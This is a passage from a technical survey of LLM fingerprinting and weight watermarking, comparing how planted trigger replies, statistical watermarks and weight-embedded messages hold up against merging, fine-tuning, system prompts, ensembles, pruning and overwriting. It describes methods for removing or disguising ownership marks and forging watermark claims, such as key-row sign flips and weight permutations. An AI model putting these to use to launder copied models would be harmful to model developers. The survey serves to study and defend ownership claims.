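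The method lowered Mistral-7B's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 64% to 55%, although three other models lost only one to three points. It also requires everyone involved to trust the judge and the registration authority, an arrangement chosen partly to prevent false claims.

### Merging

Merging requires no training, which makes it a cheap way to reuse a model without permission. In its simplest form, someone takes several models fine-tuned from the same base and adds up their changes:

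merged weights = base + α₁ × (model 1 − base) + α₂ × (model 2 − base) + …

Here α₁, α₂ and so on are the models' shares, which add up to 1. The planted reply depends on how the marked model differs from the base, so with a 10% share for that model, only a tenth of each difference remains.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, merged a marked mathematics model, WizardMath-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2-7B. The reply planted by Instructional Fingerprinting nearly disappeared once the marked model's share fell to 50%. Their own method prepares for this dilution. A developer cannot know which models a copier will add, so the base model stands in for them:

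diluted model = base + 0.1 × (marked model − base)

The developer trains the marked model until even the diluted version gives the planted reply. If a weight is 2.0 in the base and 2.5 in the marked model, it is 2.05 in the diluted one, so shifts that small have to be enough to produce the reply. Before this training, a search program looks for a trigger that already pushes the developer's model towards the reply but doesn't do the same to the base, so that training needs to change the weights less. The whole process takes under ten minutes, and benchmark scores changed by less than half a point on average.

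With this preparation, the reply survived even when WizardMath contributed only 10% of the merged model. When the team planted different fingerprints in two models and merged them with a third, both fingerprints remained readable. The reply also survived in mixtures of up to seven models, except in the seven-model mixture made with TIES-merging, which filters each model's changes before combining them. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, and pruning until the team removed 60% of the weights.

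Wu and colleagues found that other fingerprints can survive an equal merge, but unpredictably. With Instructional Fingerprinting, all the planted replies survived in 11 of 15 models and none survived in the other four. Their test was probably easier than Yamabe's, because they merged each marked model with its own unmarked version. Merging with a differently trained model adds other changes, which can interfere with the planted reply.

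Preparing a planted reply to survive merging does not help it survive distillation. Yamabe and colleagues point out that a student model learns from the source model's replies to typical prompts, which do not include the planted reply.

### Changes made by the host

A host can also hide a fingerprint without changing the weights, and may do so by accident. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, planted Instructional Fingerprinting in three chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the fingerprint as present if at least one of eight triggers worked. When a system prompt told the models to talk like a pirate, or to answer only questions about the weather, all three failed this check every time.

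Wu and colleagues tested a system prompt aimed at fingerprints, and it eliminated Instructional Fingerprinting's planted replies in all 15 of their models. That method's triggers are easy to recognize because they contain the word "FINGERPRINT". Chain & Hash uses ordinary questions as triggers. Provided the team had planted it by training all of the weights, it was unaffected in 14 of the models and kept 80% of its replies in the other.

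The ImF method makes the reply natural as well as the question. It uses steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent one. A language model writes a sentence word by word while a program encodes the developer's name, as a string of bits, in the choice of words. If the next two bits are 10, for instance, the program divides the likely next words into four groups of roughly equal probability and picks a word from the third. The developer then prompts a language model to write a question that the finished sentence would answer, revises the question until the unmarked model answers it differently, and trains the model on the pair. In one example, the question asks for a ten-word summary of scientific journals' discussions of the environment, and the reply is a plausible summary that contains a hidden message.

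With ten such pairs per model, all 15 models kept every reply under the hostile system prompt and 70% to 100% of the replies after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Twelve of the models also kept every reply in an equal merge, but Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B lost them all. When Wu and colleagues planted the pairs with LoRA instead, one model kept only 20% of the replies under the hostile system prompt and another kept only 30%.

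Natural replies offer less protection when the copied model is part of an ensemble, a group of models that answer each prompt together. In a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Fu and colleagues combined a marked model with two models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested six marked models and two ways of combining answers. The table shows the average share of planted replies that failed to appear.

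| Fingerprint | Models combined at each token | Models combined after complete replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | 100% | 78% |

Only one member of the ensemble has learned the planted reply. The others assign it a low probability, so combining the members' predictions suppresses it. The overlapping sets that Nasery and colleagues designed against colluding users do not help, because they rely on the colluders' copies all coming from one developer.

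Running three models for every prompt takes more compute than running one, but on six benchmarks the ensembles usually scored higher than the marked model alone, with only a slight loss in one case. A company might therefore adopt an ensemble for its quality and unintentionally hide a fingerprint.

Some hosts may edit the replies instead of suppressing them, which defeats a check that requires an exact match. Xiong and colleagues' check tolerates some editing. The model learns to write each passage in a Reed-Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols so that the judge can repair a limited number of errors. With four extra symbols, for example, the judge can repair any two that are wrong. The judge then scores how many words and phrases the repaired reply shares with the original passage, and accepts the reply if the score passes a threshold. The fingerprint survived deleted and added words,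 synonyms, paraphrasing and look-alike characters. Error correction doesn't help if the host refuses to answer, and a host could easily notice Xiong and colleagues' triggers because they are strings of hexadecimal digits.

### Triggers that stand out

A host can measure the perplexity of incoming prompts and block those with the highest scores. *CTCC* and *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both measured the perplexity of triggers with Llama 3-8B-Instruct. Their figures for the older methods agree, so their figures for the newer designs can be compared too.

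| Prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 48 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 166 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,048 |
| Chain & Hash, with ordinary questions | 86 |
| CTCC | 79 |
| DNF, code version | 39 |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | 276 |

A filter set to catch Instructional Fingerprinting would affect few real users, but one strict enough to catch CTCC would block many. Similarly, when Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to pick out fingerprint checks, it recognized the prompts and replies of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the natural English questions used with perinucleus replies.

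CTCC's trigger is a contradiction between two of the user's turns, such as "I don't like drinking water" followed by a remark about having drunk three bottles that day, so each message looks ordinary on its own. The developer trains the model on contradictory conversations that end in the planted reply, on conversations that begin the same way but stay consistent, and on normal conversations. The model learns a general rule, so the developer can write new triggers after old ones become public. The check requires the host to keep the earlier turns of the conversation.

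All of CTCC's triggers worked in Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B before any further changes to the models. After fine-tuning on three public datasets, the success rate was 78% to 100% in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but only 41% for Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca. In Llama 2-7B, 65% to 100% of the replies survived moderate pruning, and 80% survived the deletion of a tenth of the characters in the prompts. The CTCC team has not tested the method against MEraser.

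People contradict themselves in real conversations, which could trigger the planted reply by accident. In CTCC's tests, none of 5,000 prompts from Dolly triggered it, but those are single instructions, which give a user little chance to contradict an earlier turn. None of 200 natural conversations triggered it either. That test is more relevant, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

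DNF, a method from Xu, Zhao and colleagues, trains a model to give a planted reply only when the prompt meets two conditions. The prompt must have a certain style, such as computer code or Shakespearean English, and contain a cue that fits the style, such as a particular kind of variable name in the code. The model learns to answer normally when only one condition holds. All triggers worked in the three models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only three of 10,000 ordinary prompts drew the planted reply. An automated search for hidden replies always found the ones planted by Instructional Fingerprinting but never those planted by DNF.

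The two DNF versions suggest a trade-off between making a trigger inconspicuous and making it durable. In Mistral-7B, the code version is less conspicuous because it has lower perplexity, but only 34% of its replies survived fine-tuning on Dolly, compared with 76% for the Shakespearean version. In equal merges, 87% to 100% of the Shakespearean replies survived. When the marked model made up only 30% of the merge, simple merging left no replies in two of the models and 18% in the third. The planted reply is always "I AM A LIVE", so a host could filter it after seeing it once.

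### From exact replies to statistical signals

Gloaguen and colleagues replace the secret prompt with an entire topic or language, and the exact reply with a slight bias in word choice. In their main experiments, the marked model has this bias whenever the prompt is in French. A host cannot block the triggers without refusing every French prompt, and no single word in a reply reveals the fingerprint.

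The bias comes from the red-green watermark, a method designed for tracing text. Before each token, the method uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green quarter and a red three-quarters. It then adds 4 to the score of every green token before the softmax step, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 55 (e⁴). Normally a program does this while the model is writing, so someone who copies the model could leave the program out. The developer therefore trains the model to imitate the watermarked version's word choices in French, and also trains it on other text to keep its behaviour elsewhere close to the original.

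To check a suspect model, the developer asks many questions in French, joins the replies, removes duplicates and counts the green tokens. The test statistic is

z = (g − γ) / (β × √(γ(1 − γ)/n))

where g is the share of green tokens found, γ is the share expected by chance (0.25), n is the number of tokens, and β is a correction for the variance. An unmarked model should exceed a z of 3.09 only once in 1,000 checks.

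Suppose that fine-tuning has weakened the bias until only 27% of the tokens are green, and that β is 1. With 500 tokens, z is about 1.0, which is too low to count as evidence. It reaches the threshold at about 4,500 tokens and rises to 4.6 at 10,000. A developer can therefore make up for a weak signal by asking more questions, but this doesn't work for an exact reply that the model has forgotten.

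The team used 1,000 questions, with replies of up to 200 tokens, on Llama 3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. The check succeeded in all five runs under each of 30 conditions, including pruning half the weights, fine-tuning on French conversations, and a system prompt that told the model to answer only in English. Even when another model paraphrased Llama 3.1-8B's replies specifically to remove red-green watermarks, the check needed only about 50 questions.

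Instructional Fingerprinting and perinucleus fingerprints failed under many of the same conditions, especially after fine-tuning. But the comparison is somewhat harsh on perinucleus fingerprints. To keep false positives at one in 1,000, the formula from Nasery and colleagues requires at least 401 of 1,024 replies to match, so a model that still gave 400 matching replies would count as a complete failure.

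### Why text watermarks make poor teachers

The watermark does more harm than the first tests suggested. Gloaguen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on a French benchmark only fell from 64% to 63% after marking. But when GPT-5 mini graded the model's French replies out of ten, the average score fell from 6.9 to 4.8.

In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure and tested the model on 500 creative-writing prompts in French. Perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average grade from GPT-5 fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Most of the damage did not show up in accuracy on the French benchmark, because choosing a correct answer requires little writing. Hwang and colleagues also found that the "perplexity" in the earlier study was the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures the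 model's uncertainty rather than how well its text reads.

Adding 2 instead of 4 to the green scores weakened the watermark but still more than doubled perplexity. Adding 1 made the fingerprint undetectable after some of the changes a host might make.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the watermark's original purpose, which was to trace text. Someone doing that may have only one short passage, so the watermark has to favour green tokens at every opportunity. A developer checking a model can collect a thousand replies and needs far less evidence from each. The watermark can therefore bias fewer words, as long as biasing them does little harm.

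The proposed solution, near-tie restriction, raises a green token's score only if it was already close to the highest score. Suppose the highest-scoring token is red, with a score of 10, and two green tokens have scores of 9.6 and 6. The ordinary watermark adds 4 to both green tokens, raising them to 13.6 and 10. The weaker one was about 55 times less likely than the red token and is now tied with it. Near-tie restriction with a maximum gap of 1 raises only the token at 9.6, which was already a reasonable choice. To check a suspect model, the developer uses the original model to find the places where the top two tokens were close, and counts green tokens only there.

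The tests covered four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, again used 1,000 questions, and required a z-score above 4. At the same detectability, restricting the watermark to near-ties preserved text quality better than the ordinary watermark and three other variants. In Llama 3.1-8B, two of the best settings raised perplexity by only 2% and 4%. An equally strong bias on randomly chosen green tokens raised it by 11% and 25%, so where the bias is applied matters, as well as how sparse it is.

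A single 256-token reply was too short to reveal these sparser signals, so the developer must be able to question the suspect model at length. The tests covered changes in sampling, system prompts, quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, but not paraphrasing by the host, which considerably weakened even the stronger watermark.

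## Watermarks written into the weights

A weight watermark is a message, such as a company name or a customer number, embedded in a model's weights. A developer with access to a suspect model's weights can read the message without querying the model, so no system prompt or filter can interfere. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for image classifiers.

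### Reading bits from a weighted sum

The owner chooses a layer and writes M numbers taken from its weights as a list w. The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in row j by the corresponding weight and adds up the results:

bit j = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … + XⱼₘwM ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

With weights w = (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and a key whose rows are (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 1), the sum for the first row is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is positive and gives a 1. The sum for the second row is −0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.8, which is negative and gives a 0. An owner whose message is 11 has to change the weights until both sums are positive.

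Changing the weights of a finished network is harmful. When Uchida and colleagues tried it, they could read all of the bits only after the classifier's error rate had risen from 8.0% to 10.6%. They therefore write the message during ordinary training, by adding a second term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces):

total loss = E₀ + λ × E_R

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

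Here E₀ is the normal loss for the network's task, λ is the strength of the watermark (0.01 in the experiments), and bⱼ is the bit the owner wants. To get yⱼ, the owner passes the sum for bit j through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. E_R is large when yⱼ is far from bⱼ.

In the example, the two values of y are 0.75 and 0.31, and E_R is 1.46. One training step on E_R alone, with a learning rate of 0.3, moves the weights to about (0.27, 0.04, 0.56). The sums become about 1.3 and 0.4, so both bits are now 1, and E_R falls to 0.76.

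Embedding the message reduces accuracy little because a large network has many almost equally good settings of its weights, and training only has to find one that also encodes the message. With a 256-bit message, the classifier's error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without one. The number of weights in the list limits the message's length, since too many bits require conflicting weight values. With 2,048 bits in a list of 1,152 weights, the error rate rose to 8.93%.

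### The probability of a chance match

Suppose an owner reads a 64-bit message from a suspect model and 58 bits are correct. If the owner drew the key at random, without looking at the suspect model's weights, each bit read from an unrelated model is like a fair coin toss. This is true whatever the weights are, because a random row of the key is exactly as likely as the same row with all its signs reversed. The probability of at least 58 correct bits is

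[C(64, 58) + C(64, 59) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2⁶⁴ = 83,278,001 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹²

or about 4.5 in a trillion. Even 48 correct bits would occur only about once in 26,000 unrelated models. A message can therefore lose several bits and still be strong evidence.

Wrong keys can match a watermark far more often than chance predicts. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) tried 50 wrong keys against each of four 32-bit messages, accepting a claim if at least 24 bits matched. If each bit were a coin toss, 0.35% of trials would produce a false match. Their own watermark produced one in 200 trials, which is consistent with that rate. ELLMark, a 2025 watermark for language models, produced 176 in 200.

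The calculation also fails completely if the claimant can choose the key after seeing the weights. The simplest forgery is to draw any key, read the bits it gives, and declare them to be the message. If the message has to be a particular company's name, the forger can instead reverse the signs in every key row that gives a wrong bit. In the example, the row (−1, 2, 1) gave −0.8 with the original weights, so (1, −2, −1) gives 0.8. Every bit then matches, even though the forger had nothing to do with the model, and the altered key looks as random as an honest one.

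Generating the key from a short seed stops a forger from reversing single rows, but the forger can still try many seeds. About 220 billion attempts would be enough to match 58 of 64 bits, which is feasible for a determined forger, but matching all 256 bits of a longer message is infeasible. An honest owner can avoid the problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the key and the message before release, as Adi and colleagues proposed for trigger images.

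### EmMark and quantised weights

Training a large language model again for every watermark is expensive, so Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *EmMark*, write the message into a finished model. They designed the method for quantised models, whose weights are small whole numbers, often because the model has to run on a phone or another small device. The owner follows four steps:

1. Give every weight a score, where lower is better. Half of the score is 1/|W|, which favours large weights W because a change of one matters less to them. The other half favours weights that handle strong signals in the full-precision version of the model.
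2. Keep the weights with the lowest scores in each layer as candidates, about 50 or 60 for every bit.
3. Use a secret seed to pick one candidate per bit.
4. Add 1 to the weight for one value of the bit and subtract 1 for the other.

A weight of 6 becomes 7 or 5, a change of 17%, whereas the same step would change a weight of 2 by 50%. To read the message, the owner finds the same positions again and subtracts the original weights. Favoring strong signals is meant to protect the message, since scrambling these weights to remove it should also damage the model.

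Zhang and Koushanfar watermarked OPT and Llama 2 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, embedding 300 bits per layer in 8-bit weights and 40 in 4-bit weights. Average perplexity and accuracy did not get worse, but changing randomly chosen 4-bit weights raised perplexity by 2.29 on average. A 4-bit model with 2.7 billion parameters could hold up to 100 bits in each of 192 quantised layers, or 19,200 in total, before quality fell.

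The proposed defense against forgery requires a claimant to reproduce the watermark positions from the full-precision model's internal activity, which only the real owner has. This stops a forger from naming convenient positions, provided the judge can confirm that the activity data is genuine.

### A message in the choice between equivalent models

*EmMark* slightly changes the function the model computes and relies on measurements to show that the change is harmless. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the fact that many sets of weights compute the same function. In the two-neuron network described earlier, one order of the neurons could stand for 0 and the other for 1.

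For a real model, the owner draws 256 function-preserving transformations at random for a given part of a layer, for instance 256 ways to reorder its neurons. One byte (eight bits) of the message determines which one the owner applies. To read the byte, the owner applies each of the 256 separately to the original weights and finds the version closest to the suspect model's weights.

Reordering attention heads and neurons stores two bytes per layer, rescaling stores another two, and changes to the query and key matrices that cancel each other out store one. Across Llama-7B's 32 layers, the total is 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits. Each kind of change takes seconds to apply and requires no graphics processor.

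An unrelated model has a 1/256 chance of matching any given byte, so a few correct bytes are enough to identify a marked model. The chance of it matching at least eight of 64 bytes is about one in five billion. The method is therefore suitable for tracing leaks by marking each copy separately. The owner must keep the original weights, because the message has no meaning without them.

### SEAL and the model's internal representations

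Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, store the message in the hidden states that a model produces when it processes certain facts. The weights change, but the owner reads the message from the model's internal activity. The procedure is as follows:

1. The owner secretly selects one fact per bit that the model already predicts with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
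2. For each fact, the owner draws two random directions at right angles to each other, v₀ and v₁, as long as the model's hidden states.
3. A search finds a shift δ that turns the hidden state for "Paris" at a chosen layer towards v₀ or v₁, depending on the bit, without making "France" a less likely answer.
4. The owner changes a feed-forward matrix so that the model produces the shifted hidden state by itself.

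The last step uses a formula from model editing, a technique for changing individual facts in a trained model:

Δ = (Σᵢ δᵢkᵢᵀ) × (C + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, kᵢ is the matrix's input when the model processes the subject of fact i, and C summarises the matrix's inputs for other text. The formula keeps changes small in directions where inputs from ordinary text tend to be large.

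To read a bit, the owner runs the suspect model on the fact and checks whether the hidden state has a higher cosine similarity with v₀ or v₁. A claimant who picks the directions afterwards can cheat here too, by swapping v₀ and v₁ wherever the bit is wrong.

The team marked six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and could store up to 1,024 bits. They also developed a black-box check based on the model's scores for selected next tokens. After fine-tuning, this check misread three of 1,024 bits.

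Dai and colleagues propose accepting only an exact match, which an unrelated model would produce with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ for 64 bits. This is stricter than necessary and would reject a real copy with one wrong bit. They suggest fixing this with an error-correcting code, and a threshold such as 58 matching bits out of 64 would also work.

### Three meanings of "harmless"

All three language-model designs are described as harmless, but the word means something different for each.

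Fernandez and colleagues use "harmless" to mean that the marked model computes exactly the same function as the original. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round the numbers they store, and different weights produce different rounding errors. With all the transformations combined, the marked model's most likely next token differed from the original's in 1.77% of cases. Most of these were probably near-ties, where either token would be acceptable.

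EmMark changes the function the model computes, so the evidence that it is harmless comes from tests. On average, the watermark did not change perplexity on Wikipedia text or accuracy on four multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks. Such tests may miss a loss elsewhere. With the French watermark in the previous section, for example, accuracy held up but writing quality collapsed.

SEAL deliberately alters the model's representation of certain subjects but is meant to preserve its answers. The search in step 3 explicitly protects only one fact about Paris, so other knowledge about Paris depends on the general protection in the editing formula. Across 15 benchmarks, scores differed from the original model's by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512. Dai and colleagues call this negligible. They do not state the unit, but the COPA result shows that the scale runs from 0 to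 1. The reported difference on COPA with 64 bits is 0.010. COPA has 1,000 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by at least 0.1 percentage points, and 0.010 must mean one percentage point rather than a hundredth of one. The average differences are therefore about two percentage points with 64 bits and six with 512, which is not negligible for longer messages.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning

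The table shows how much of the message the owner could still read after common changes to the model. The figures for Fernandez and colleagues are in bytes, and the others are in bits.

| Watermark | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 100% | No test | 100% with 65% of the layer's weights removed, 99% with 80% |
| EmMark | 44–53% | Starts from quantised weights | No test |
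| Fernandez and colleagues | 100% | 99.4% at 3 bits | 100% with half the weights removed |
| SEAL | 99.5–100% | 99.6–100% at 8 bits | No test |

EmMark's poor result comes from Zhang, Xu and Zhu, who fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, OPT-125M, on medical, legal or mathematical text. After one round, the message could be recovered no more accurately than by chance. Zhang and Koushanfar had ruled out such a test, arguing that people fine-tune quantised models by adding separate small matrices, which leaves the marked weights unchanged, and that pruning an already compressed model ruins it. But the omission matters because a copier can convert the weights to a more precise format and train all of them.

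The strong results for the other two language-model designs also have limits. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned only one marked model. In SEAL's main tests, the copier changed only layers 5 to 10 by default. In a harder test, the SEAL team fine-tuned some of the later layers that carried the message and still read every bit correctly with white-box access.

To test SEAL's resistance to distillation, the team put the message into a student model and then trained that student on a teacher's outputs. The reported result shows that the message survives this training, but not that it passes from a marked teacher to a new student.

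### Re-ordered neurons

Reordering neurons can ruin a message that depends on the positions of weights. In the worked example, swapping the outer two weights after training changes the bottom sum from about 0.4 to −0.2, and the message from 11 to 10.

Uchida and colleagues partly anticipated this. They average the weights over all the filters in the marked layer, so reordering those filters does not affect the watermark, although reordering the previous layer's outputs still does. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, found that white-box watermarks were all vulnerable to reordering and proposed restoring the neurons to their original order before reading the message. The same repair should work for EmMark, because its owner has the original weights for comparison, but its creators did not test this.

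Realignment cannot recover a message encoded as an ordering. The method of Fernandez and colleagues resists accidental changes very well, but a copier who knows the method can wipe out the message by applying new random transformations of every kind. The owner could still show that the model is a copy, but could no longer tell which recipient leaked it. The researchers acknowledged this weakness in 2023, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) repeats the warning.

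A watermark can survive these transformations if its message is placed in a quantity they do not change. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the product QKᵀ of the query and key matrices. If a copier multiplies Q by an invertible matrix P and adjusts K to compensate, P and its inverse cancel in the product.

Reordering inside a feed-forward network should not affect SEAL, because the resulting hidden state is the same. Reordering or rotating the hidden state itself would turn it away from v₀ and v₁, and the owner would have to undo the change before checking for the watermark. The main experiments include neither case.

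### A second owner's mark

A copier may also write a new message over the old one, either to destroy it or to claim the model. Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit message with a different key to three layers of different sizes:

| Numbers available in the layer | Wrong bits in the original message |
|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% |

The damage falls as the available space grows, because the two messages then conflict less over the same weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes overwriting as a weakness of the scheme. Even in the smallest layer, however, about 177 of the 256 bits were still correct, which has a probability below one in a billion in an unrelated model. The owner could show that the mark was there but might not be able to recover an unknown customer number from it.

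EmMark's original message survived better. Zhang and Koushanfar changed up to 300 weights per layer with the same method but a different seed and settings. They could still read over 95% of the message after this attack had reduced the model's accuracy to below 20%.

With the method of Fernandez and colleagues, a second mark of the same type is another set of function-preserving transformations, so it can erase the first message without harming the model. SEAL's main experiments do not include a second mark. Two owners would use different facts and random directions, and hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so both marks may be able to coexist.

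LineageMark handles models with several owners. In open development, one team may adapt another team's model and pass it on, and each may want its contribution to remain detectable. Like Uchida's scheme, LineageMark reads each bit from the sign of a weighted sum. The owner's key determines which weights enter the sum and whether each is added or subtracted. If the sum is not far enough on the correct side of zero, LineageMark spreads a small correction over many weights, without training.

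Zhang, Xu and Zhu put four owners' 32-bit messages into one model, fully fine-tuning it between each message and the next. All four could still be read without error in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, as could 12 messages in a separate test. A short message spread over a whole language model leaves far more room than 256 bits in 576 numbers. Very strong fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 0.01, still damaged the mark, leaving only 78% of the bits correct. The key also selects weights by row and column, so reordering neurons would scramble the message unless the owner realigned them before reading it.

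### Continued pretraining and recent models

None of the main experiments described so far approaches the scale of continued pretraining, which can use hundreds of billions of tokens. LineageMark's three rounds of fine-tuning are the closest test for a language model, and its results with high learning rates suggest that enough change to the weights would erase the message.

Most of the evidence also comes from old models. EmMark's tests used OPT and Llama 2, Fernandez and colleagues used the first Llama, and the newest models in SEAL's tests were from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. LineageMark appeared in 2026 but used only OPT models from 2022.

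The main exception is PPMoE, a method for mixture-of-experts models by Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Three of their five models came out in 2025 or later: Moonlight-16B, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B. Each licensee receives a copy with a different code of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values. The owner trains 64 small changes to the attention matrices, one for every value in every position. To make a licensee's copy, the owner adds the 16 changes that spell out the code, without further training:

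marked weights = original weights + change₁ + change₂ + … + change₁₆

There are 4¹⁶ possible codes, about 4.3 billion, or 32 bits. To identify a leaked copy, the owner subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights and estimates how much of each of the 64 changes is present. In unaltered copies, the estimates were above 0.9998 for changes the owner had added and 0.0001 for the others, so the team read every code correctly.

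When a prompt contains a secret trigger, the changes also steer the model's router, which decides which experts process a token, towards a particular expert. This gives the owner a second way to read the code, and allows a black-box check that got at least 98.8% of the symbols right from text alone.

The two white-box readings, from the routing and from the attention weights, fail under different conditions. When Liu, Shin and Wang removed the least-used half of the experts in the marked layers, they could still read all of the symbols from the attention weights, but only 33% to 59% from the routing, because many of the chosen experts were gone. Reading from the weights also recovered every code after quantisation to 3 bits. If a copier has disguised the weights with function-preserving transformations, the owner first aligns them with the original. After alignment, the estimates were still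 at least 0.996 for changes that were present and at most 0.001 for the others.

If several licensees average their copies, the owner can estimate what share of them had each symbol. With 10,000 licensees and the standard set of 64 changes, the owner could identify all members of groups of up to five. The limit rose to eight with 128 changes and to 20 with 192.

The models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but the losses were uneven. Moonlight fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 55.8% to 49.9% on programming, while Gemma 4 lost two to three points on each. At least 98% of the symbols were still readable from the routing after fine-tuning, but the test was short. It ran for 300 steps of two examples each, and those 600 examples are far fewer than even the 52,000 in Alpaca.

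## Comparing weights when one model can be written in many ways

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them even if nobody planted a watermark. The simplest method is to write each model's weights as one long list and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, compared 14 models with Meta's LLaMA-7B in this way. The ten derived models scored between 99.58% and 99.98%, including one that its makers had trained further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. The four independent models scored between 0.95% and 1.51%. Fine-tuning moves each weight by very little compared with its size, whereas two unrelated lists of billions of numbers are almost always close to perpendicular.

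The team also tried to remove the similarity by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instructions with a penalty for staying similar to the original. When similarity had fallen to 97%, the average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 87% the model was close to guessing. However, the experiment tested only one way of changing the weights. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity of only 0.51 between Llama 2-7B and Llemma, a working model derived from it.

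A copier can disguise a model's weights without training it. In the two-neuron network from the first section, swapping the neurons changes every number in the file and none of the outputs. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) shuffled the feed-forward neurons of a real model, and the cosine similarity between the shuffled and original matrices fell to 0.00. This happens because the formula multiplies each weight by an unrelated one after shuffling, and the positive and negative products cancel out.

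### Equivalent versions of a transformer

The main function-preserving transformations of a language model act on three parts of it: the hidden state, the attention heads and the feed-forward neurons.

Every layer reads from and writes to the same hidden state, a list h of n numbers. A copier can rotate this list by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves all lengths and angles. R has the property that RRᵀ is the identity matrix, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The copier then multiplies every matrix that reads the hidden state by Rᵀ, so that a query, for example, comes out as before:

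(hR)(RᵀQ) = hQ

Matrices that write to the hidden state are multiplied on the right by R. Reordering the n positions and flipping some of their signs are special cases of rotation.

Before the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, most current models divide the hidden state by its overall size and then multiply each position by a learned number, its gain. Rotating the hidden state keeps its size the same but mixes positions with different gains, so it can change the model's output. A copier can avoid this by multiplying the gains into the next matrices and setting every gain to 1, after which any rotation works. An investigator should do the same to both models before comparing them, because moving the gains changes those matrices too.

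Attention offers more freedom. It runs in several parallel heads, each with its own slice of Q, K, V and O. Within a head, the attention score between tokens i and j depends on

(hᵢQ)(hⱼK)ᵀ = hᵢ QKᵀ hⱼᵀ

so only the product QKᵀ matters, and a copier can replace Q by QC and K by K(C⁻¹)ᵀ for an invertible matrix C. The same trick works for V and O.

Rotary position embedding, which most current models use, restricts C for queries and keys. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. The copier can still rotate each pair, or enlarge it in Q and shrink it in K, but cannot freely mix pairs that rotate at different speeds. V and O have no such restriction. The copier can also reorder whole heads.

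The third way to write the same model differently is to re-order its feed-forward neurons. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that re-ordering gives only a discrete set of equivalent models, and adds rotations in the attention part, which give a continuous range. The paper uses these symmetries to line models up before merging them, but someone could also use them to disguise a copied model.

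### HuRef's invariant terms

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues looked for quantities that none of these changes affect. They take the embeddings of a fixed list of tokens as the rows of a matrix X and compute three products for a layer:

M₁ = X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ

M₂ = X V O Xᵀ

M₃ = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

W₁ is the matrix leading into the feed-forward neurons, and W₂ is the matrix leading out of them. Each entry of M₁ is roughly what the attention score from one token to another would be if their raw embeddings entered the layer.

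Suppose a copier rotates the hidden state by R and also applies C inside the heads. X becomes XR, Q becomes RᵀQC, and Kᵀ becomes C⁻¹KᵀR. The first product is then

(XR)(RᵀQC)(C⁻¹KᵀR)(RᵀXᵀ) = X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ

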